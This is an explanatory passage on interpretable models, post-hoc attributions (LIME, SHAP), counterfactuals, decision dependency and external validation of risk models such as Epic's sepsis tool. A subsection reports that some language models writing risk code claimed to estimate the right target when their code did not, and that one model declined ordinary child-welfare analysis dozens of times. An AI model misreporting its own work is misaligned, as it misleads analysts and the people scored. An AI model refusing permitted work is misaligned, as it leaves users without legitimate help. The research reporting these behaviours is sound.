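The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. The term b is a starting value, and f₁ might be a curve showing how risk changes with age. A reader can look at each curve separately, because the model only adds them up. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, that raises the risk to at least 23%.

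### How readability exposed the asthma error

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, presents the pneumonia model and describes the earlier project that motivated it. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a team member also had a system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

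According to a first-hand account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have removed the care that kept their death rate low. The same decision dependency threatens the child-welfare hotline. The networks' high accuracy on test data did not reveal the danger to asthmatic patients, because those in the test data had also received intensive care.

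The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to correct it. It still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact a weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

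Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with a few curves for pairs of facts, to the records of 14,199 of these patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.8% of the time. The figure was 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. So on these data the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma pattern was visible again, and so were two that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The curve for heart rate led the researchers to an error in the data, which contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

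An expert can repair the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the expert has to get the new value from elsewhere, since the records contain little information about asthmatic patients who did not get intensive care. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal effects. Adding or removing one fact and refitting the model would change the curves for other facts correlated with it.

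The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors knew. A false pattern that matches people's expectations is much more likely to go unnoticed when they inspect the model. If a hotline model exaggerated the danger to children in poor families, a screener who already believed in that danger would find the curve reasonable.

### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that works with any model one can run. To explain a single prediction, LIME goes through five steps:

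1. Divide the case into parts that a person understands, such as the words of a document.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its prediction.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to these predictions. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple sum g that minimises

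Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. A limit on the number of parts keeps g short. The idea is that even a very crooked surface looks fairly flat if one stands close enough to it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As in the pneumonia project, the test data had the same quirk as the training data, so measuring accuracy did not reveal the problem. Here, though, a post-hoc explanation exposed the error without anyone having to replace the model first.

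LIME's explanation depends on how the case is divided into parts and how quickly π(z) falls with distance. Some model behaviour cannot be expressed in the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of important patches will not reveal that the colour mattered. The explanation also depends on a random sample of altered copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no simple sum will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure how well the sum matches the model on the altered copies and show users the result.

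### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

LIME's weights are a feature attribution, an explanation that divides a prediction among the input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which attributions satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and a starting value. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players, meets all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP.

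Suppose a hotline model uses only two facts: whether there was an earlier call about the family and whether a parent was recently in jail. It gives 10% if neither is true, 20% for the earlier call alone, 30% for jail alone and 60% for both. A family with both facts therefore scores 50 percentage points higher than a family with neither. To divide those 50 points between the two facts, the Shapley rule adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

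| Order | Earlier call adds | Jail adds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier call first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Jail first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The attributions are 20 points for the earlier call and 30 for jail, which add up to 50. Separately, the two facts would raise the score by only 10 and 20 points. The other 20 points arise from the combination, and the rule splits them equally. For n features the general formula is

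φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, f(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, and the factorials count the orders in which S comes just before i.

These numbers hold only in comparison with a family that has neither fact. Other comparisons give other attributions for the same family and the same model:

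| Compared with | Starting value | Earlier call | Jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family with neither fact | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| A family with only a parent in jail | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| A family with only an earlier call | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| An average over all four kinds of family, equally common | 30% | 12.5 | 17.5 |

All four rows are correct. SHAP normally compares a score with an average over some population, so whoever chooses the population influences whether jail looks like the main reason for the score. A parent who sees only "jail: 17.5 points" cannot tell what the score was compared with.

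Exact calculation takes a lot of computing time when there are many features, so analysts often simplify it by assuming that the features are independent. They may then run the model on people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old parent with a 15-year-old child.

Correlated features also raise a problem that better computation cannot solve. When two features carry much the same information, models that rely on different features can be almost equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can then be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete (ranking every pair of features) all at once. If one model relies more on income and another more on postcode, the ranking must change between models, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features unranked.

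### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, a bank tells an applicant that they would have qualified for the loan with $1,000 less debt. To find such a statement, a program searches for the closest set of facts x′ to the applicant's own facts x for which the model gives the other answer:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being on the other side of the threshold

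Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running it on x′, without the bank revealing how the model works. But the statement is only about the model. The program just edits the inputs, whereas counterfactual fairness involves tracing how a different race or sex would have changed a person's whole life.

In the invented hotline model, suppose the county flags families above 25%. For the family with both facts, removing the earlier call lowers the prediction to 30%, which is still flagged, while removing jail lowers it to 20%, which is not. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "no flag if no parent had been in jail", and it doesn't mention the earlier call. With a threshold of 50%, removing either fact would prevent the flag, so there are two equally short explanations and someone has to choose between them.

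The choice of d matters just as much. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since paying off $1,000 is easy for some applicants and out of reach for others. The program also has no information about circumstances outside the database. A parent who is told that the prediction would have been different if they had stayed out of jail cannot act on that explanation, even though it correctly describes the model.

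### What an attribution cannot reveal

If income counted in your favour in a prediction, it doesn't follow that more income would help further, though people often read a positive attribution that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than a guess. The theorem covers every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

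Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 70%, when the average score is 50%. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be +20 points. This is true whether the score rises steadily with income or peaks just below the applicant's income and then falls, since either model could produce the same two scores. But a pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second. The attribution misses this difference because it compares the applicant with people whose incomes may be very different, while the applicant wants to know how a small change in their own income would affect the score.

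Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works with many features, provided the models under consideration are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. If a method of reading attributions recognises every falling curve at least 80% of the time, it will also call some rising curves falling at least 80% of the time. A coin weighted to land on "falling" 80% of the time does equally well. The same limit applies to testing whether a feature matters at all near the applicant, so an attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. Researchers studying cancer trials had relied on that inference when they took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that some entry criteria had no effect on survival.

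The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might do better on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested how well attributions answered both questions. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

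The proof leaves a good deal intact. SHAP attributions still add up exactly to the difference between a prediction and its baseline. For linear models, attributions show the direction of each feature's effect. A model's slope at a point also correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. The proof applies only to features that can take more than a few values, such as income, and not to yes-or-no facts. Someone who wants to know what a change would do can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model with limited steepness responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, but this procedure directly tests what the person wants to know.

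### Why a simpler score can be less fair

Simplicity can cause unfairness, even though people can inspect an interpretable model for it. This matters because the limits of post-hoc explanations make interpretable models look like the safer choice. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider an institution that ranks applicants and admits the best. They measure its efficiency by the average quality of the people admitted, and its equity by the share who come from a disadvantaged group.

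Their theorem assumes that an applicant's true quality depends on their features and not on their group. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group has fewer people with the features that make for high quality, that this imbalance grows steadily towards the top, and that there are no exact coincidences in the averages. Finally, it assumes that a simple score lumps together people who differ in quality and gives them all their average, as happens when a developer drops a feature or uses a short decision tree.

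The following figures are invented. A college has 2,000 applicants, half from each group, and 240 places.

| Application | Chance of graduating | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong grades and strong essay | 90% | 600 | 50 |
| Strong grades only | 50% | 200 | 150 |
| Strong essay only | 40% | 150 | 200 |
| Neither | 10% | 50 | 600 |

To keep its rule simple, the college stops reading essays and draws lots among the 1,000 applicants with strong grades. The next table compares that rule with three others.

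| Rule | Disadvantaged students admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lots among everyone with strong grades | 48 | 182 |
| Lots among advantaged applicants with strong grades | 0 | 192 |
| Lots among everyone with strong grades and a strong essay | 18 | 216 |
| The 50 disadvantaged applicants with both first, then lots among the others with strong grades | 80 | 188 |

The last rule beats the simple one on both efficiency and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple score there is a more complicated one that does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number. A more general version of the theorem also covers points scores that ignore group membership and give the same total to people whose true prospects differ.

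Their other result explains the second row. Among applicants with strong grades, 80% of the advantaged and 60% of the disadvantaged would graduate, because more of the advantaged also have strong essays. If a college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group tells it nothing more. If it stops reading them, it can raise its graduation rate by discriminating against disadvantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and one interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

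Explainability and fairness can therefore conflict in principle, but less broadly than the title *Simplicity Creates Inequity* suggests. In the third row, the more accurate rule admits fewer disadvantaged students than the simple one, so complexity alone does not bring equity. The rule that improves both measures treats applicants with identical records differently according to their group, which the law may forbid. The theorem also assumes that true quality is known, whereas a real college would have to estimate it from imperfect records. It defines equity as a share of places, so it does not address whether error rates are equal, which a court might care about instead.

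### Whether to simplify, explain or validate

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model would do as well, and that one nearly always would. For data made up of meaningful facts, such as age and past arrests, Rudin reports little difference in accuracy between complex and simple methods. For example, COMPAS, the tool in the Broward County dispute, draws on more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS found three rules that make errors at similar rates on the same county's data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

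Rudin adds that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation can also mislead when its predictions match the model's. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce a model's predictions well even if the model never used race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake for fitting its own model of COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and drawing conclusions about COMPAS from it. This criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates.

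Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would make sellers of black boxes report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since it would replace a general argument about accuracy with measured results for each task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that some applications might need a black box, though Rudin has not yet found one.

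It is also unclear how much of a model a person can take in. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Caruana and colleagues call their model of hospital readmissions intelligible, but it has more than 4,000 terms. They explain a patient's score by listing the few terms that contribute most. Those terms are part of the model itself, which LIME cannot guarantee of the terms in its explanations.

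Defenders of post-hoc explanation start from the models that institutions already have. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that many of the best models are not interpretable, and that a method that works on any model lets people compare very different models on the same terms. They claim only that an explanation is faithful near the case in question. Rudin replies that anyone troubleshooting such a system then has to check two models, the original and the one that explains it.

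The usefulness of an explanation depends partly on what the recipient can do next. A developer who learns that the word "Posting" drives a prediction can delete it and run the model again, so the explanation is useful even if it might be wrong. A parent who receives a list of reasons from the county usually cannot run the model, and has to take the list on trust. Bilodeau and colleagues advise settling on a precise question and testing the model directly. A developer could do this immediately, but the advice would help a parent only if the county ran the tests on request.

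A third group thinks that both sides overrate explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never depended on it as much as people suppose. Doctors prescribe many treatments because trials show they work, without knowing why, and their judgements mix theory with habit and experience. London therefore prioritises reliable evidence of performance over interpretability. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, and two colleagues similarly argue that post-hoc methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that careful validation is a more direct route to safety.

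The pneumonia project is a difficult case for this view, because the neural networks passed their test. Testing them at another hospital might not have helped if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. London could answer that the proper test is a trial in which doctors act on the predictions and researchers count the deaths. The project had planned a clinical trial, and the team rejected the networks because of the risk to patients in that trial. Reading the models helped the team decide which were safe enough to enter a trial, but did not replace the trial.

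Validation also measures average accuracy, while a person with a score usually wants to know about one case. Rudin notes that clerks make typing errors when they enter the answers for COMPAS. If each of 130 answers had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. A validation study could correctly measure the tool's overall accuracy, including the effect of typing errors, but defendants could not learn from it whether their own files contained one.

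## Tests of whether models predict the right thing and still work elsewhere

A test on recorded data shows only whether a model's predictions match the records. If the records hold the wrong quantity, a model can pass the test and still mislead its users, as the neural networks in the pneumonia project did. Evaluators should therefore check the target first, then whether the model can predict it in other places and years.

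### What would have happened without the decision

A hotline screener wants to know what will happen to a child if the county does not investigate. Because of decision dependency, the county's records do not show this for the children it investigated. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, express this difference in causal inference notation. X is what the county knows about a family when the call comes in. T is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it did not. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had without an investigation. The screener needs E[Y(0) | X], the average of Y(0) among families with facts X, but a model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X].

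Two invented kinds of family show how far apart these can be.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated in the past | 80% | 20% |
| Harmed if not investigated | 50% | 25% |
| Harmed if investigated | 10% | 20% |
| Harmed according to the records | 18% | 24% |

A model trained on all the records would rank kind B above kind A, and the county would send its investigators to the families they help least. Testing the model on other records from the same county would not expose the mistake, because those records show the same rates of 18% and 24%.

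The remedy is to learn only from the families whom the county did not investigate:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In the example this gives the right answers, 50% and 25%. The equation needs several assumptions:

- Conditional ignorability: among families with the same X, the decision to investigate was unrelated to what would have happened without it. This allows the step from E[Y(0) | X] to E[Y(0) | X, T = 0].
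- Consistency: for a family the county left alone, the recorded outcome is Y(0). This allows the step to E[Y | X, T = 0].
- Overlap: for every X that needs a prediction, the county left some families alone. If it always investigated calls about injured babies, no record shows what happens when it doesn't.
- No interference: investigating one family does not change the outcome for another.

Ignorability is the assumption most likely to fail, because screeners hear things on the telephone that never get entered in the database. Suppose half the calls about kind A sound alarming and half sound calm, and that without an investigation, 80% of the alarming cases and 20% of the calm ones would lead to harm. If screeners investigated 90% of the alarming cases and 70% of the calm ones, three quarters of the uninvestigated cases would be calm. The formula would then give a rate of 35% instead of the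 true 50%. This is closer than 18% but still too low, and the error could not be detected from the recorded data.

Sometimes the earlier decision hides the outcome altogether, a problem researchers call selective labels. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The same formula applies, with T = 0 for the people who got the loan or were released. The missing outcomes affect testing as well as training. If judges released those who seemed reliable in the courtroom, a new model's record on released defendants will look good even if it badly underestimates the risk from those who were jailed.

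Correcting for decisions does not fix other faults in the target. Zhang and Coston use a second call about the same child within six months as a proxy for harm, but some harmed children never prompt a second call. Their healthcare example predicts the cost of care, a proxy for need that has caused errors in a real system.

### Whether language models notice the problem

Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write this kind of code, and may let the models decide what to predict. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure or comparison method to use.

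Zhang and Coston tested whether language models choose well by asking 11 of them, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to write a risk model in each of three settings: child-welfare screening, enrolment in a healthcare programme and enrolment in job training. Each request described the task and the data and included ten example rows, and some versions added guidance. The code counted as correct if it trained only on people who had not received the intervention, reweighted those people to represent everyone, or included the decision as an input and set it to "no" when predicting. An automated judge scored the responses. In the main check on the newer models, its scores matched a human's on 104 of 105 pieces of code.

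| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how decisions affect outcomes | First six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain account of how decisions affect outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | First six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
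| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unguided request named the recorded outcome as the thing to predict, so a model that predicted it was following instructions. This only partly excuses the models, because a county official who had never heard of decision dependency would word the request in much the same way. The newer models clearly had the relevant knowledge, since they used it when given a few sentences about the setting. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because those data are famous in causal inference and were probably in the models' training data. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, wrote correct code in all 30 unguided responses about employment but in only 7 of 30 about child welfare.

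In 57% of their unguided child-welfare responses, the newer models described the problem but failed to fix it in the code. Most of these responses warned that the predictions were not risks without intervention, which helps only analysts who read the explanation rather than just running the code. The first six models' responses were less transparent. When these models were given a plain account of the setting, 8% of their responses were misleading, nearly always because they claimed to estimate the right target when the code did not.

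Correct responses also usually omitted the assumptions their code depends on. When the request told the models to train on people without the intervention, only 2% of correct responses from the first six models named any assumption this requires, compared with 21% from the newer models. An analyst who doesn't know about ignorability, one of these assumptions, is unlikely to ask what the screeners heard on the telephone.

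The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and Zhang and Coston read the code without running it. They also left out 44 child-welfare responses in which a model declined the task, 43 of them from one OpenAI model.

### Four tests of generalisability

Once the target is right, the next test is how well the model predicts it for new people. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

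Testers can make the new people more or less different from the old ones.

| Test | New cases | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sample | Set aside at random from the original data | Any quirk of the place or period, since both halves share it |
| Later period | Same institution, after the training data end | Local habits that have not changed, such as who gets tested |
| Another site | A different hospital or county | Habits the two sites share, and differences at a third site |
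| New population | People of a kind the training data lacked | Failures in groups too small to measure |

The last three are forms of external validation. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) distinguishes reproducibility from transportability. A model is reproducible if it works on new people from the same population, and transportable if it works on a different but related population or on data collected differently. A model can be reproducible without being transportable.

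New data may differ from the old records in three ways. In a covariate shift, the people differ but the same facts carry the same risk, as when a county gets more calls about teenagers. In a prior probability shift, the base rate changes. In a concept shift, the same facts carry a different risk. Concept shift is the hardest to repair from the old records, because they describe a relationship between facts and risk that no longer holds.

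The AUROC can miss some of these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. If everyone's risk halves, a model may still rank people as well as before while predicting twice the true risk for each of them. Checking calibration would reveal this, but researchers often don't do it. Yanan Hu and colleagues note in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) that 56 of 71 studies in one large review did not report calibration.

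External tests are also still uncommon in some areas. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) reviewed 75 studies and found external validation in 27 and prospective evidence in three. Performance can drop considerably in external tests. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy people whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

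### Leakage and the Epic sepsis model

A test can also go wrong through data leakage, where the model is given information that would be unavailable or useless when someone needs the prediction. In the simplest form, the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. A subtler form uses facts recorded after the event being predicted. For example, a hotline model that used "family has a caseworker" would look very accurate if the county assigned caseworkers only after confirming abuse.

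Both leakage and poor transport came up with one widely used model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

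In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUROC of 0.63. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap between this result and Epic's higher figure to Epic's definition of sepsis, not to a calculation error. That definition relied on billing codes and he considered it imprecise, so the dispute was partly about what the model should predict.

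Later tests showed that Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies with more than 900,000 cases and got 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Performance fell less for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, which the same meta-analysis put at 0.70, close to the company's own 0.73.

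Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested how much of the model's remaining accuracy came from doctors' own judgement. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so a high score might only mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and counted only predictions made before a cut-off, which they moved progressively earlier.

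| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

In the last row, the one that matters for an early warning, the model did no better than chance. Some of the fall may come from the test's design, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and an early cut-off leaves less data and fewer chances for a high score. Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had published evidence that the same model benefited patients under different workflows. Both this result and Epic's claim could be true, since an alert might speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering. But the model would have disappointed a hospital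 that bought it to find patients whom its doctors had overlooked.

### What the second version achieved

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can train on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. To compare sites, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

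| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Leakage also seems to be a much smaller problem, because counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the new version's AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03.

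The table also shows why one number is not enough to judge whether a model transfers. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The same score also means different things at different hospitals, even after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more cases than it did at 14. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital, which would favour Emory and MetroHealth, where more cases began in the emergency department.

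Even the good results leave staff with many false alarms. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. As Epic recommends, the figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and those patients had no reliable score.

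This study has a different form of decision dependency. Its definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and doctors at all four sites were seeing the model's alerts. If an alert prompted those orders, it could help to produce the outcome it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

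Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They trained the new version on early-2023 patients from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Performance did not decline over those months. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train the model, 0.94 on the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 on one designed for public health surveillance.

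The choice of patients mattered even more than the choice of definition. In about two thirds of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below those who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC on the first definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all visits. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with its admitted patients.

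There is also some doubt that any of these definitions is the best target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports that 153 clinicians, shown descriptions of real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the standard research definition. A model that flags patients a few hours before they meet that definition could still do so after these clinicians would have started treatment.

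### Trials that do not transfer and lives that are hard to predict

A hospital can retrain a sepsis model on its own patients, but for many predictions nobody knows which differences between places matter. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve in several international trials of antipsychotic drugs. The models did well on patients from the trial that supplied their training data but no better than chance on patients from the other trials. Training on all but one of the trials did not improve predictions for the one left out. These were controlled trials of similar drugs for the same diagnosis, with careful measurement, so one might have expected the patterns to carry over more easily than between ordinary clinics. The result concerns one illness and one type of treatment,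 but it shows that success on a single test can be weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

In other cases a model predicts poorly even at home. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams the same data on more than 4,000 American families. An existing study had followed the children from birth, and the data included almost 13,000 variables up to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, among them the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had held back, using

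R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives about 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average for everyone. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four expert-chosen predictors, so complex methods and thousands of extra variables added little.

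There are two possible reasons for such a low ceiling, and they call for different responses. The average squared error of any model splits into two parts:

average error = variation among people with identical recorded facts + error in learning the average for those facts

More families or a better algorithm can reduce only the second part. Reducing the first requires different facts, some of which do not exist yet when the prediction is made. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for both parts by interviewing 40 of the families at length. They concluded that one should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Events after the last survey can change a child's course, and no survey covers everything that matters.

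The Challenge does not prove that these outcomes are unpredictable, because all 160 teams used data on the same few thousand families and were predicting six years ahead. A hotline model that predicts six months ahead may do better. But the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who sells a long-range prediction about a child or a family, and it suggests comparing every such product with a four-variable regression first.

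### Why fairness at one hospital can fail at another

Models often become less accurate in a new place, but those that are more accurate where they were developed are usually also more accurate elsewhere. Fairness carries over less reliably from one place to another.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. The training cases came from an American remote diagnosis service. On other patients of that service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so the model would have passed most fairness checks. On 1,843 patients in Colombia, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86 points.

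To find the cause, they tested separately whether the patients, the conditions and the photographs differed between the two places. All three did. The Colombian patients were older. Even among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one country than in the other. The photographs also differed between the countries for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one condition in older women, for example, a typical Colombian case had five photographs and a typical American case had three.

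These differences matter because each measure of fairness is guaranteed to carry over only if a particular requirement is met. A gap in equalised odds will stay the same if patients from the same group with the same diagnosis look alike to the model at both sites. For demographic parity, all patients from the same group must look alike to the model at both sites, whatever their diagnosis. When patients, conditions and photographs all change together, neither requirement is met, so either gap could change.

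Correcting a model for fairness at one site can make it less fair at another. Schrouff and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients from the general units of a Boston hospital, then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. The adjustment reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but raised it from about 7 points to 11.4 in the same hospital's cardiac units.

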